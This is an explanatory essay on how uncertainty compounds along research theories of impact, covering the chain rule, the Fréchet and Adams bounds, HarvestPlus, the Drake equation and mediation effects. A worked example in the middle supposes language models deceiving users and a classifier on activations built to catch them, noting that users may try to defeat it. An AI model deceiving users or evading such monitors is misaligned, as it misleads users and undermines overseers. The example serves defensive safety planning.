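# Compounding uncertainty in research theories of impact

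## A research plan as a chain of causes

A theory of impact is an account of how a piece of research should lead to a stated benefit. For example, a plant geneticist may hope to reduce malnutrition, or a computer scientist who studies the inner workings of language models may hope to stop an AI system from deceiving its users. Several steps separate the research from the benefit, and other people take most of them. If every step must succeed, the uncertainty compounds, and a plan may be unlikely to work even though each step looks sound. Its chance of success depends on the number of steps, the odds at each one, and whether the steps tend to succeed or fail together.

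Programme evaluators usually call such an account a "theory of change". They often set it out as a logic model, a diagram or list of stages that runs from inputs (money, staff) through activities and outputs (a paper, a tool) to outcomes (changes in what people do) and a final impact. *Theory of Change in Complex Research for Development Programmes* (Chapman, Boodhoo and colleagues, 2023) examines how twelve British-funded research hubs, with a combined planned budget of £200 million, developed their theories of change. The funder wanted a draft in the proposal, and its guidance at that stage, a two-page document, suggested a simple chain from inputs to impacts. Many hubs ended up with something close to that chain. Chapman and colleagues judge that these simple diagrams often worked well enough for explaining a hub to its partners, though they left out how one stage would bring about the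 next.

That omission matters for estimating the odds. Kneale, Thomas and colleagues (2018) distinguish the two terms on this point in *Causal Chain Analysis in Systematic Reviews of International Development Interventions*. A logic model shows the stages and the arrows between them, while a theory of change must also state the assumptions about how and why each part leads to the next. In an example from Innovations for Poverty Action's *Theory of Change*, "training leads to higher income" leaves out two steps, knowledge and applied skills. In the full chain, training leads to knowledge, knowledge to applied skills, and skills to higher income, and each of these three links can succeed or fail.

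### Why research chains are long

Many programmes that involve no research also have long causal chains. Masset (2022), in *How can we evaluate complex interventions?*, treats the long causal chain as a distinct type of complexity and gives the example of Educate!, a job-training programme in Ugandan secondary schools. For it to work, schools must agree to take part, materials must be available, pupils must learn the right skills, and employers must want those skills.

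Research adds further links before these. The result has to be true and to hold outside the conditions in which the researcher found it. After that the researcher has little control, because a result has no effect until somebody uses it, and potential users have their own budgets and priorities. The evaluation guidelines for the British hubs accounted for this by dividing change into spheres of influence. A project had direct influence over its activities, outputs and intermediate outcomes, and only indirect influence over anything further along.

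Long chains of causes create a difficulty for evaluators of agricultural research that Douthwaite, Proietti and colleagues (2023), in *Outcome Trajectory Evaluation (OTE)*, call the "long-causal-chain problem". They attribute part of it to the common practice of judging a project by the theory of change that its staff wrote at the start. The timescales alone make this awkward, because an evaluator who arrives when the grant ends can observe only the first few links. In *Using Outcome Trajectory Evaluation to Assess HarvestPlus' Contribution*, Douthwaite, Johnson and Wyatt (2022) estimate that early-stage agricultural research realistically takes 10, 20 or 30 years to achieve large-scale impact, while grants last two, three or five.

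They propose that the evaluator instead start with an outcome that has already happened, such as a new government policy, and reconstruct the whole system of people, institutions, knowledge and technology that produced it. To guide this work, the evaluator uses a "middle-range theory", an existing piece of social science that covers a family of similar cases and is narrower than a universal theory but more general than the story of one project. The evaluator then asks what the project contributed. This order makes it harder to credit the project with everything that happened around it.

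Douthwaite and colleagues applied the method to HarvestPlus, a programme that breeds staple crops with more iron or zinc. Crop breeders at CGIAR, a global agricultural research organisation, began exploring the idea in the late 1990s. HarvestPlus followed in 2003, Rwanda released its first iron-rich beans in 2010, and by 2018 about 420,000 households there were growing them. The evaluator interviewed 18 people and drew up timelines for national breeding programmes in Bangladesh, India and Rwanda. The team's middle-range theory was Kingdon's account of "policy windows", short periods when advocates can connect a problem, a solution and the politics of the moment. Douthwaite and colleagues concluded that the three breeding programmes would very probably not exist without HarvestPlus's funding. They found no evidence of a deliberate effort to train "champions", although they would have expected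 one from the theory.

This is persuasive as a history of how a chain held together. It gives much less help to someone about to begin a project, and the paper states that the method does not suit forecasting. HarvestPlus chose the three cases, and all three counted as successes, so they cannot show what share of such chains hold.

Some evaluators doubt that a chain is the right picture. According to *Towards a complexity-aware theory of change for participatory research programs*, the logic models of the large agricultural funders assume a predictable, linear path to adoption and so miss other ways research does good. Douthwaite, Johnson and Wyatt add that when an outcome emerges from many interacting actors, it is almost impossible to say whether any one contribution was necessary. If so, the system as a whole can produce the outcome even when some steps fail. Every step may still have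 to succeed along a single route, meaning one complete chain from a result to the outcome, so a researcher who plans around one route has to ask how likely that route is.

### What one arrow hides

The most careful treatment of that forward-looking question is *Making predictions of programme success more reliable* (Cartwright, Charlton and colleagues, 2020). It starts from the complaint that the arrows in ordinary diagrams don't show what has to be in place for one stage to cause the next. It then lists six types of assumption that a good theory of change should spell out. Two cover why the programme as a whole should work and in what kinds of setting. The other four apply to every arrow: the principle by which the cause produces the effect, the support factors that must be present, the derailers that could stop or shrink the effect, and the safeguards that could keep the derailers out.

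One of their cases is a phone application for community health workers in Indonesia, who weigh small children at monthly clinics. The application works out whether a child is growing properly, which workers used to do by hand and often got wrong. The final aim is better-nourished children, and several arrows lead to it. The first arrow alone, from "managers introduce the application and order staff to use it" to "staff record infants' weights in the phones", depends on many conditions. The health workers must be able to use the application and agree that it is good for the families they serve, mothers must bring their children to the clinic regularly, and other duties must not crowd the task out. Further concerns come from local knowledge: some of the workers are volunteers who may get too little training, some clinics have a poor phone signal, and electricity for charging is sometimes a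 problem.

Epidemiologists draw such a set of conditions as a "causal pie", in which all the slices must be present together. Cartwright and colleagues draw one for the international blocklisting of Nigeria over money laundering in 2001, which preceded reforms and the country's removal from the list in 2013. Its slices include the government's worry about foreign investment, a president with a background in anti-corruption work, arrests of prominent people, and technology that made officials more accountable to the public. They suggest that a different set of conditions might also have worked, with a committed judiciary and police force making up for a president without that background. They recommend marking one slice with a question mark, because planners will almost always have missed something, and they warn that even a full pie may only raise the chance of the effect.

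Spelling out the conditions a plan depends on is useful because planners do leave out major ones. Cartwright and colleagues mention programmes that paid parents to take their children to clinics that did not exist, and an American agency that supported irrigation training for farmers some years before the irrigation scheme would be finished.

So the probability written beside an arrow is the probability that every slice is present. Someone who writes 0.9 beside the first arrow in the Indonesian case after considering only whether the health workers would be willing has estimated only one slice.

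### Link, marginal and chain probability

An invented example helps distinguish three probabilities that are easy to confuse. Suppose researchers publish 100 findings. The first link succeeds if a finding holds up when another team repeats the work, and 50 findings do. The second link succeeds if a company builds the finding into a product. Companies use 30 of the 50 findings that held up. They also use 10 of the 50 that did not, perhaps because nobody at those companies checked.

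The link probability is the probability that a link succeeds, given that every earlier link has succeeded. Companies use 30 of the 50 findings that hold up, so the link probability of the second link is 0.6. The marginal probability is the probability that a link succeeds, whether or not the other links do. Companies use 40 of the 100 findings, so the marginal probability of the second link is 0.4. The chain probability is the probability that all the links succeed. Of the 100 findings, 30 both hold up and are used, so the chain probability is 0.3.

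The rule that connects them is the ordinary rule for joint probability:

P(both links succeed) = P(first succeeds) × P(second succeeds, given that the first did) = 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3

Each additional link adds another factor, which is the probability that the link holds given that all the earlier ones did. The rule is exact even when the links are not independent, because the conditional probabilities already account for any dependence. Multiplying marginal probabilities instead can give the wrong answer. In this case it gives 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, which is a third too low because companies were more likely to use a finding that had held up. If companies had preferred findings that failed, the same mistake would have made the plan look better than it was.

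It is easy to mistakenly use a marginal probability where the chain requires a conditional one. For example, a researcher might look up how often companies adopt published methods, when the estimate requires the adoption rate among methods that have already passed every earlier test. That rate is usually harder to find.

### Probability, size and evidence

A longer chain can lower the probability of success, shrink the effect, or weaken the evidence. Discussions of long chains often conflate these three changes, although any one can happen without the others.

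The effect can shrink even when no link fails. Cartwright and colleagues note that a missing stage stops the process, whereas a weak stage dilutes or threatens the outcome. For example, the Indonesian application might correctly identify 300 underweight children, health workers might advise the mothers of 150 of them, and 40 of those mothers might be able to change what the child eats. Every link would have worked, in the sense that each stage caused some of the next, but most of the benefit would be lost. Calling a link a success or a failure therefore requires a threshold, such as a number of children or a size of change. A lower threshold raises the probability of success but makes the success worth less. Two people who disagree about a link probability may have different thresholds in mind.

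Evidence tends to thin out towards the end of the causal chain, where outcomes arrive late and have many causes. Kneale and colleagues compare two reviews of sanitation programmes. One directly assessed the final outcome, diarrhoea, and found that safer disposal of human waste generally reduced it, but the studies differed too much for the reviewers to estimate the size of the effect. The other followed the chain and pooled results for intermediate outcomes such as latrine use. It provided more information about how the programmes worked and how to design them, but the long-term effects remained unclear.

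HarvestPlus has the same difficulty in the middle of its chain. Published estimates from 2018 and 2019 put the number of Bangladeshi farmers who had ever grown its zinc-rich rice at anywhere from 250,000 to 1.5 million. In the three countries, Douthwaite and colleagues counted at least four trials of whether the crops improve health. Two had published favourable results, which HarvestPlus publicised widely. The evaluators found no mention of the other two in the material the programme had made easily available online.

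A sixfold spread in the estimates is little help in judging whether farmers adopted the rice. A definite number of them had grown it, whichever survey was closest. Thin evidence widens the range of probabilities that a reasonable person could assign to a link, but it is not by itself a reason to choose the bottom of that range. There can also be excellent evidence that a link usually fails.

### A detector for deceptive answers

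An invented example from AI safety illustrates these definitions. While a language model produces an answer, it computes large arrays of internal numbers called activations. Suppose a team trains a simple classifier on a small model's activations and finds that the classifier can tell deceptive answers from honest ones. The team hopes that AI developers will run the classifier on the systems they offer to the public and catch deception before it does damage. Six links connect the finding to that benefit.

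| Link | Link probability |
|---|---|
| The finding is real | 0.8 |
| It holds on frontier models, the most capable of their time | 0.6 |
| It works under deployment conditions | 0.5 |
| A developer adopts it | 0.4 |
| It stays in use as models change | 0.7 |
| It prevents harm that other safeguards would have missed | 0.5 |

The numbers are illustrative. Nobody has measured them, and readers can replace any that seem too high or too low. Each is a link probability as defined above, so the 0.4 is the chance that a developer adopts a detector already known to be sound, to carry over to the largest models and to work in deployment. The chance that a developer adopts the detector from an arbitrary paper on detecting deception could be quite different. The product of the six numbers is a little over 0.03.

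Each row is a causal step that depends on its own set of conditions. The finding might not be real if, for example, the deceptive answers in the training data happened to be longer and the classifier had learned to measure length. In deployment, the detector has to work on long conversations and against users who try to defeat it. With a million honest answers a day, a false-alarm rate of one per cent also produces 10,000 false alarms daily, and someone has to decide what to do with them. Adoption here means that a developer uses the method in a system that it trains or deploys. That requires engineers with time to spare, a tolerable computing cost, and a manager who thinks detecting deception is worth the effort.

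Staying in use is a separate link because adoption can lapse. Each new model has different activations, so somebody must retrain and retest the detector for it. Rwanda's iron beans are a mild parallel. After HarvestPlus reduced its funding in 2018, the national programme went from five bean breeders to two within three years, although iron beans remained a priority there.

The last link depends on what would have happened without the detector. If a filter on the model's output or a human reviewer would have caught the same deceptive answer, the detector made no difference even though it worked. The 0.5 also doesn't specify the size of the benefit, since it covers both a minor fraud and a catastrophe until someone sets a threshold. Evidence will also be hardest to get for this link. The team can check the first link itself within months, and perhaps the second if a developer grants access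 to its models, but a harm that never happened may leave no record.

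## How confidence falls as links are added

The rule for two links extends to a chain of any length. It follows from the usual definition of conditional probability:

P(B given A) = P(A and B) / P(A)

Multiplying both sides by P(A) gives the two-link rule. To add a third link, C, treat "A and B" as a single event and use the same rule again:

P(A and B and C) = P(A and B) × P(C given A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

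Further links follow in the same way. The definition of conditional probability does not apply when P(A) is zero, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) notes that some logicians avoid the problem by treating conditional probability as a basic notion. The exception hardly matters for a research plan, because if an early link cannot succeed, neither can the chain.

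If 10,000 teams had findings like the deception detector and faced the same six link probabilities, the number with every link intact so far would fall, on average, as follows.

| Link | Link probability | Teams still on course | Probability of getting this far |
|---|---|---|---|
| The finding is real | 0.8 | 8,000 | 80% |
| It holds on frontier models | 0.6 | 4,800 | 48% |
| It works under deployment conditions | 0.5 | 2,400 | 24% |
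| A developer adopts it | 0.4 | 960 | 9.6% |
| It stays in use as models change | 0.7 | 672 | 6.7% |
| It prevents harm that other safeguards would have missed | 0.5 | 336 | 3.4% |

The chain fails about 29 times in 30, even though each link has at least a 0.4 probability of holding and a reviewer who looked at the links one at a time might find nothing alarming.

The steps can be multiplied in any order, as long as each probability is conditional on the steps already counted. The earlier example of 100 published findings had a chain probability of 0.3. Companies used 40 of those findings, and 30 of the 40 had held up, so starting from the last step also gives 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.3. Causal order is usually more convenient because a planner can imagine that the earlier steps have worked and ask what would happen next.

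### Chains of equal links

The decline is easiest to see when every link has the same link probability, p. A chain of n links then succeeds with probability pⁿ.

| Number of links | 0.7 each | 0.8 each | 0.9 each | 0.95 each | 0.98 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 80% | 90% | 95% | 98% |
| 2 | 49% | 64% | 81% | 90% | 96% |
| 3 | 34% | 51% | 73% | 86% | 94% |
| 4 | 24% | 41% | 66% | 81% | 92% |
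| 6 | 12% | 26% | 53% | 74% | 89% |
| 8 | 6% | 17% | 43% | 66% | 85% |
| 10 | 3% | 11% | 35% | 60% | 82% |
| 20 | under 0.1% | 1% | 12% | 36% | 67% |

If every link is equally likely to hold, each new link lowers the chance that the whole chain holds by the same proportion. With a probability of 0.8 per link, for example, the second link lowers that chance by 16 percentage points and the tenth by fewer than three.

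Confidence in a chain decays exponentially as links are added, so it has a half-life measured in links. If the confidence in each link is p, the total falls to one half after log(0.5) / log(p) links, which is about 3.1 links when p is 0.8, 6.6 at 0.9 and 13.5 at 0.95. When the doubt per link (1 − p) is small, dividing 0.7 by it gives nearly the same answer (0.7 / 0.05 = 14), so halving the doubt about every link roughly doubles the half-life.

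A planner can also start from a target probability and work out how likely each link must be. For even odds over six links, each link needs a probability of about 0.89, the sixth root of one half. Three links would need 0.79 each, and ten would need 0.93. None of the detector's links reaches 0.89, including the first, which the team can check for itself. Six equal links of 0.57 would give the detector's 3.4 per cent.

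### Why counting links proves little

The number of links in a plan depends partly on how finely somebody has described it, so these figures alone don't show that a plan with eight links is worse than one with four.

A planner could split the detector's fourth link, adoption by a developer, which has a link probability of 0.4, into two links. The first is that engineers at the developer try the detector (0.8), and the second is that, given that they have tried it, a manager agrees to pay for running it on every conversation (0.5). Since 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, the new chain of seven links has the same 3.4 per cent chance as the old chain of six. The fifth link, staying in use, could become twelve monthly links if the period is a year. Each would have a probability of about 0.97, and together they would still come to about 0.7. Links can also be merged without changing the chain's overall chance.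 For example, "the finding is real and holds on frontier models" is a single link at 0.48.

Splitting changes the answer only if the planner gets the new numbers wrong. Someone who splits adoption and keeps 0.4 for both halves has cut the chain to 1.3 per cent. Someone who writes 0.8 for both, because each half sounds likely, has raised it to 5.4 per cent. The detector itself is no better or worse in either case. The second half is the easier one to get wrong, because it concerns only managers whose own engineers have already tried the method. (Psychologists have studied which way people tend to err, but the arithmetic is the same for any error.)

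Adding links rightly lowers the estimate when they include a requirement that the planner had forgotten. Suppose a charity gives "training leads to higher income" a probability of 0.6 after considering only whether employers pay more for skilled workers. If it wrote out the steps in between, knowledge and applied skills, it would see that it had not considered whether the trainees learn anything, and it should lower its estimate. If the 0.6 had already allowed for poor learning, writing out the steps should not change it.

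A chain also gets longer when the planner aims at a more distant outcome. The detector has a 9.6 per cent chance of adoption and a 3.4 per cent chance of preventing harm that nothing else would have caught. Comparing two plans by length therefore works only if both start and end at the same kind of point. A proposal that stops at "developers adopt the method" looks safer than one that continues to the final benefit, but possibly only because its chain ends earlier.

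The number of steps in a causal chain is also a poor guide to how confidently an effect can be attributed to a cause. *Bounding Causes of Effects with Mediators* (2019) examines how well data can show whether a cause produced an effect in a particular case when the cause works through a series of intermediate steps. It considers chains of any length and finds that two steps that differ from each other can be enough to reach the largest lower and upper bounds on the probability of causation that any chain allows.

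### A guarantee that needs no conditional probabilities

Conditional probabilities are often hard to find. A planner may have only a marginal probability for each link and no idea how the links affect one another. In *The Logic of Uncertainty*, Edgington (1995) starts from the general form of this problem. Someone knows that an argument is valid and thinks, without being sure, that its premises are true, and the question is how that should constrain their view of the conclusion. A theory of impact fits this description if its premises are that each link succeeds and its conclusion is that the whole chain does.

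The doubt about the conclusion of a valid argument is at most the sum of the doubts about its premises, where the doubt about a statement is one minus its probability. This is the usual answer, and it is named after the philosopher Ernest Adams, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Suppes (1966) with proving it first.

If a chain has six links, each with a marginal probability of 0.98, each link fails in two of every 100 cases. At most 12 cases fail, which happens when no two links fail in the same case, so the chain probability is at least 0.88. Multiplying the six probabilities as if the links were independent gives 0.886, barely more than this minimum. A planner with six links this strong doesn't need to worry about how they interact.

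The guarantee weakens quickly as the doubts grow. At 0.9 per link, the six doubts sum to 0.6, so the bound guarantees only 0.4 for the chain, compared with 0.53 under independence. At 0.8, the doubts sum to 1.2, and the bound guarantees nothing because the sum exceeds 1. The detector's six numbers are link probabilities, so the chain rule gives an exact answer without the bound. If a planner had only marginal probabilities of the same size, the doubts would be 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.5, which sum to 2.5, and the bound would again guarantee nothing.

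*On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences* (Adams and Levine, 1975) states that if an argument needs every premise, the doubt about its conclusion can be as large as the sum of the doubts about its premises. No formula can therefore guarantee a smaller doubt from the same information. If the sum exceeds 1, the conclusion can have a probability of zero. When each premise carries a doubt of 0.1, an argument must have fewer than ten premises to guarantee its conclusion a probability above zero.

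Adams and Levine argue that logic alone doesn't permit anyone to multiply marginal probabilities, because doing so assumes that errors are independent, which is a claim about the world that needs its own evidence. They call an inference "deceptively deductive" when its logic is sound but its conclusion would have no guaranteed support without that assumption. For example, if six links each have a marginal probability of 0.8, multiplying gives a 26 per cent chance that all six hold, but without assuming independence the guaranteed minimum is zero.

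They think redundancy can avoid this problem, and that it is typical of real reasoning from many uncertain premises. In their example, a telephone survey asks 1,000 people about their party, and 629 say they are Democrats. It would be rash to conclude that exactly 629 are Democrats, because a single false report could make the count wrong. The conclusion that at least 600 are Democrats is much safer, because it can still be true if a number of the reports are false.

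A refined version of the bound accounts for such redundancy by weighting each premise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with a conclusion that requires p and either q or r, while a fourth premise, s, is irrelevant. The doubts about the four are 1/11, 2/11, 2/11 and 4/11. Their plain sum is 9/11, a very weak guarantee. In the refined version, p counts in full, q and r count half each because either can stand in for the other, and s drops out, so the doubt about the conclusion is at most 3/11. If every link in a plan is necessary, every premise counts in full and the refined bound is the same as the plain sum.

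Adams and Levine restrict these results to plain factual statements. They note that when the premises are conditionals ("if the detector works in deployment, a developer will adopt it"), the bound can be a product of probabilities instead of a sum of doubts, and the guarantee can be much stronger. This is the practical reason to estimate link probabilities for a research plan. The detector's six conditional probabilities multiply to 3.4 per cent, while the same figures treated as marginal probabilities would guarantee only a lower bound of zero.

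### Small errors in every link

Every figure so far takes the probabilities as given, but nobody knows them to the second decimal place. If a planner puts six links at 0.8 each, the whole chain has a 26 per cent chance of holding. If the true figure for each link is 0.9, that chance is 53 per cent, and if it is 0.7, it is 12 per cent. Most people couldn't confidently defend or dispute an error of 0.1 in either direction, but over six links the high and low results differ by a factor of four and a half. With ten links, the same error gives a range from 3 to 35 per cent.

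This happens because proportional errors multiply. Raising one link from 0.8 to 0.9 increases it by an eighth, and increasing six links by an eighth doubles their product. The detector example is even more sensitive because its links have lower probabilities, so a change of 0.1 is proportionally larger. Adding 0.1 to each of its links gives a product of 9.1 per cent, and subtracting 0.1 from each gives 1.0 per cent.

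These are the extreme cases, in which every error points the same way. Errors in opposite directions largely cancel. Three links at 0.7 and three at 0.9 give 25 per cent, almost the same as six at 0.8. A planner whose errors go both ways may therefore still get a reasonable total, but one who is slightly too optimistic about every link will be badly wrong. Calculating the total to more decimal places doesn't correct this. "Somewhere between 1 and 9 per cent" is a fairer estimate for the detector than "3.36 per cent", even though 3.36 per cent is the correct product of the numbers in the table.

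### When the probabilities are themselves uncertain

A planner can give each link a range of probabilities instead of a single number, then work out what the ranges imply for the whole chain. The resulting spread of chain probabilities is lopsided. Suppose that each of six link probabilities is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.9 (an average of 0.7), independently of the others. The median chain probability is 9 per cent, which occurs when three links are high and three are low. There is a 1 in 64 chance that all six are high, which gives 53 per cent, and the same chance that all six are low, which gives 1.6 per cent. The best case is 44 points above the median, but the worst is less than eight points below it, because a product of probabilities cannot fall below zero. The few very good cases pull the mean up to 12 per cent.

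The product of many independent, uncertain positive quantities tends towards a lognormal distribution, meaning that its logarithm tends towards a bell curve. This is because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, and a sum of many independent quantities tends towards a bell curve. A lognormal distribution has a hump at the low end and a long tail to the right, and its mean always exceeds its median.

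The best-known use of this fact concerns life in space. In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked why, with so many stars, nobody had seen any sign of other civilisations. People often approach the question with the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors to estimate the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy. The factors include the rate at which stars form, the fraction of habitable planets on which life begins, and the number of years for which a civilisation remains detectable. People usually put in one best guess for each factor. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) argue in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* that this practice creates most of the puzzle.

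Sandberg and colleagues begin with a toy model in which nine factors multiply to give the chance of intelligent life at any one star. Each factor could lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2, so the best guess for each is 0.1, and the product of the best guesses is one in a billion. In a galaxy of 100 billion stars, that gives 100 expected civilisations and a probability of about 4 in 10⁴⁴ that the galaxy is empty. When they instead drew the nine factors at random from their ranges many times, the galaxy was empty 21 per cent of the time. The mean was still 100 civilisations, but the median was only about nine.

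The two methods give different answers because all the stars share the same nine factors. When each factor is set to its best guess, an empty galaxy would require 100 billion independent failures, one for each star. When the factors are given ranges instead, it requires only that several of them be low, because that gives every star poor odds at once.

Their full model used a realistic range for each factor of the Drake equation. For the origin of life, they used a distribution with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude, because nobody knows how readily chemistry turns into biology. The mean number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy was 27 million, and the median was 0.32. The probability that the number is below one was 52 per cent. Lumina, a company that makes modelling software, rebuilt the model and got 48 per cent.

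The result depends mostly on that one factor. When Sandberg and colleagues set all the other factors to the most optimistic values in the literature, the probability was still 41 per cent, so a reader who thinks biologists know more about the origin of life than the model assumes has good reason to reject the numbers. The main model also treats the factors as uncorrelated, but the team tested two ways they might be connected and found only modest effects.

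In a research plan, the gap between mean and median will be far smaller, because few people are unsure of a link probability by 50 orders of magnitude. For a single project, the chance of success is the mean of the product of the link probabilities. When the uncertainties are independent, this equals the product of the means, so the width of the ranges makes no difference. If the six numbers for the detector are the means of someone's ranges, the chance of success is 3.4 per cent however wide those ranges are.

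The width of the uncertainty starts to matter when many projects depend on the same unknown quantities, as the stars do. Suppose 20 teams each attempt the chain from the start of this discussion, in which every link probability is either 0.5 or 0.9, and each link's probability is the same for every team. A funder who used the average of 0.7 for every link would calculate an 8 per cent chance that all 20 fail. Allowing for the uncertainty raises that chance to 20 per cent. The expected number of successes is a little over two in both calculations, but the second gives higher chances both of many successes and of none.

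Climate researchers also describe uncertainty that grows along a chain, but they mean that the range of values they can't rule out gets wider. A diagram in *Canada in a Changing Climate*, adapted from Füssel (2003), shows uncertainties "ballooning" along a causal impact chain until the estimates of costs and benefits at the end are highly uncertain. Each stage is a quantity, such as a temperature or a sum of money, that will have some value whatever happens, so no link has to succeed.

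As yes-or-no links are added to a chain, the probability that they all hold falls, and once it is below 50 per cent, each further fall makes the outcome easier to predict. Someone who gives a plan a 50 per cent chance of success has little idea whether it will work, but someone who gives it 3.4 per cent can be fairly sure that it will fail. The common remark that "uncertainty compounds" can therefore mean either that the range of possible outcomes widens or that success becomes less likely, and these call for different responses. A coastal town facing a wide range of sea levels may want defences that it can raise later, while a research funder facing a low chance of success must decide whether the potential benefit is large enough to justify the grant.

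### Multiplying effects instead of probabilities

Even when every link in a chain holds, the final effect can be smaller than planners hoped because each stage changes the next by less than they expected. The effects of the stages are again multiplied together. Social scientists study this as mediation, in which a programme changes an intermediate variable, the mediator, which then changes the outcome. *Predicting OptimaL cAncer RehabIlitation and Supportive care (POLARIS)*, a plan for pooling trials of cancer rehabilitation, sets out the standard procedure. The analyst estimates the programme's effect on the mediator (path a), then the association between the mediator and the outcome, adjusted for the programme (path b). The indirect effect is a × b. The total effect is the indirect effect plus the direct effect, which covers everything that does not pass through the mediator.

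If a course raises pupils' confidence by 0.5 standard deviations, and each standard deviation of confidence raises their marks by 0.3 standard deviations, the indirect effect on marks is 0.15 standard deviations. If marks then affect earnings with a coefficient of 0.4, the indirect effect on earnings is 0.06 standard deviations. In behavioural research an extra stage usually shrinks the effect, but it need not, because path coefficients, unlike probabilities, can be negative, and some can exceed 1.

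In 1996, William Hansen and Ralph McNeal, who study programmes to keep teenagers off alcohol and drugs, proposed a planning rule they named the law of maximum expected potential effect. If a programme works by changing a mediator, such as a skill or an intention, the strength of the link between that mediator and behaviour limits how much the programme can change behaviour. *Skill vs. Disposition* (Hansen and McNeal, 2025) applies the rule to data pooled from 25 projects. The skills that such programmes often teach had weak correlations with drug use: 0.14 for making decisions, 0.17 for setting goals and 0.18 for refusing offers. The correlation for a pupil's intention not to use drugs was 0.51.

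If the effects of the two links are simply multiplied, a course that raised refusal skills by 0.8 standard deviations, a large effect for any school programme, would reduce drug use by about 0.14 standard deviations. The same improvement in intentions would reduce it by about 0.4. (Hansen and McNeal's printed equation also divides the product by a term containing standard errors and sample sizes, so its results are on a different scale.) Better teaching would not remove the limit on the skills course, because that limit comes from the second link, between refusal skills and drug use. *Steps in the design, development and formative evaluation of obesity prevention-related behavior change trials* makes the same point about diet and exercise, and adds a third stage, in which the behaviour must itself strongly affect health, or changing it will not help.

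Hansen and McNeal checked the idea on 630 American pupils, mostly aged 12 or 13. Some took a course aimed at attitudes and intentions, some took that course plus a second one on skills, and the rest took neither. The first course improved attitudes and intentions compared with taking neither, and those changes lowered the odds of recent alcohol use by about 14 per cent and of recent smoking by about 21 per cent. Neither course measurably improved skills, so Hansen and McNeal could not test the effect of better skills. The study was small, and the pupils were not randomly assigned.

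The smoking result is a reason for caution about products like a × b. The course reduced smoking through its effect on attitudes, but its direct effect was a much larger and statistically significant increase in smoking. That increase may be an accident of how the groups were formed, since the pupils who took the course were already more likely to smoke. Still, a × b measures only one path, and a programme can have a good effect through the path in its diagram while its total effect is bad.

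The ceiling also depends on the correlation behind it. Teenagers who intend to avoid drugs may differ in other ways from those who don't, and if so, changing a pupil's intentions would do less than 0.51 suggests. Multiplying averages can also mislead. Lecture slides for *DATASCI 385*, a course on experimental methods, point out that the average of a × b across people equals the average of a times the average of b only if the two do not vary together. Suppose that half of a class responds fully to a programme and would also benefit fully from the change (a = 1 and b = 1), while the other half does neither (a = 0 and b = 0). Multiplying the averages gives 0.25, but the true average effect is 0.5. If instead the pupils who respond are exactly those who would not benefit, the averages still multiply to 0.25, but the true average effect is 0.

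## What happens when links depend on each other

The chain rule already allows for dependence, so errors arise only when someone multiplies marginal probabilities instead of link probabilities, as in the example of the 100 published findings.

Risk analysts make the same mistake. Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues (2004) put "All variables are mutually independent" first in a list of myths about dependence in *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis*. They complain that many analysts assume independence as a shortcut even when the evidence is against it, and others because they have no evidence either way.

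### The Fréchet bounds

A planner who knows nothing about dependence can still use the marginal probabilities to limit the answer. The limits are called the Fréchet bounds, after the mathematician Maurice Fréchet, who proved them in 1935, although George Boole had the basic rule in 1854. If n links have marginal probabilities a₁ to aₙ, then

max(0, a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all links succeed) ≤ min(a₁, a₂, …, aₙ)

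The upper bound holds because a chain can't succeed more often than any one of its links does. The lower bound is one minus the sum of the doubts, so it restates the sum-of-doubts guarantee. We can't tighten either bound without knowing something about how the links are related.

If six links each have a 0.8 probability of holding, the probability that they all hold can be anywhere from 0 to 0.8, and is 0.26 if the links are independent. In a set of 100 projects where each link fails 20 times, there are 120 failures in total. If they all fall on the same 20 projects, the other 80 succeed. If they are spread so that every project has at least one, none succeed.

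| Links, each with a marginal of 0.8 | Lowest possible | If independent | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 64% | 80% |
| 3 | 40% | 51% | 80% |
| 4 | 20% | 41% | 80% |
| 6 | 0% | 26% | 80% |
| 10 | 0% | 11% | 80% |

Assuming independence can't cause a large error when there are two strong links, but with ten, the true probability that they all hold could be zero or seven times the product of their individual probabilities.

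Sometimes a planner can't measure the dependence between two links but knows whether it is positive or negative. Ferson and colleagues give the example of components that share a manufacturer and a repair history, where an analyst might be confident that the dependence can only be positive. In that case, the product of the two individual probabilities is the lower limit on the joint probability, so a pair of links at 0.8 each has a joint probability between 0.64 and 0.8. If the dependence can only be negative, the product is the upper limit and the range is 0.6 to 0.64. For longer chains, the product is a lower or upper limit only under a stronger condition.

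### A shared assumption

Positive dependence often arises because several links depend on the same assumption. Suppose a plan has six links, and each is more likely to succeed if next year's AI models work much as this year's do. That assumption has a 0.7 chance of being true. Each link succeeds with probability 0.95 if it is true and 0.45 if it is false. The links are otherwise independent.

The marginal probability of each link is still 0.8:

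0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.45 = 0.8

The chain probability, however, is about 0.52, twice what independence would give:

0.7 × 0.95⁶ + 0.3 × 0.45⁶ = 0.515 + 0.002 = 0.517

The reason is that early successes are evidence that the assumption is true. Out of 1,000 such plans, the assumption is true for 700 and false for 300. The first link holds for 665 of the 700 and for 135 of the 300, so among the plans that get past it, the assumption is true for 83 per cent. A planner who has seen the first link succeed should therefore give the second link a probability of 0.87 instead of 0.8.

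| Link | Chance that the assumption is true, given the successes so far | Link probability | Chance of getting past this link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 83% | 87% | 69% |
| 3 | 91% | 91% | 63% |
| 4 | 96% | 93% | 58% |
| 5 | 98% | 94% | 55% |
| 6 | 99% | 94% | 52% |

Multiplying the link probabilities in the third column gives 0.52, as the chain rule requires. By the fourth link, the success of the earlier links has made it almost certain that the assumption is true, so the remaining links add only their own small risks of failure.

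With six links, the chain probability is twice the product of the marginals, and this ratio grows with the length of the chain. With ten links, the same model gives 42 per cent, compared with 11 per cent under independence, and with twenty it gives 25 per cent, compared with 1 per cent. The chain still becomes less likely to succeed as links are added, but its probability falls much more slowly than it would under independence.

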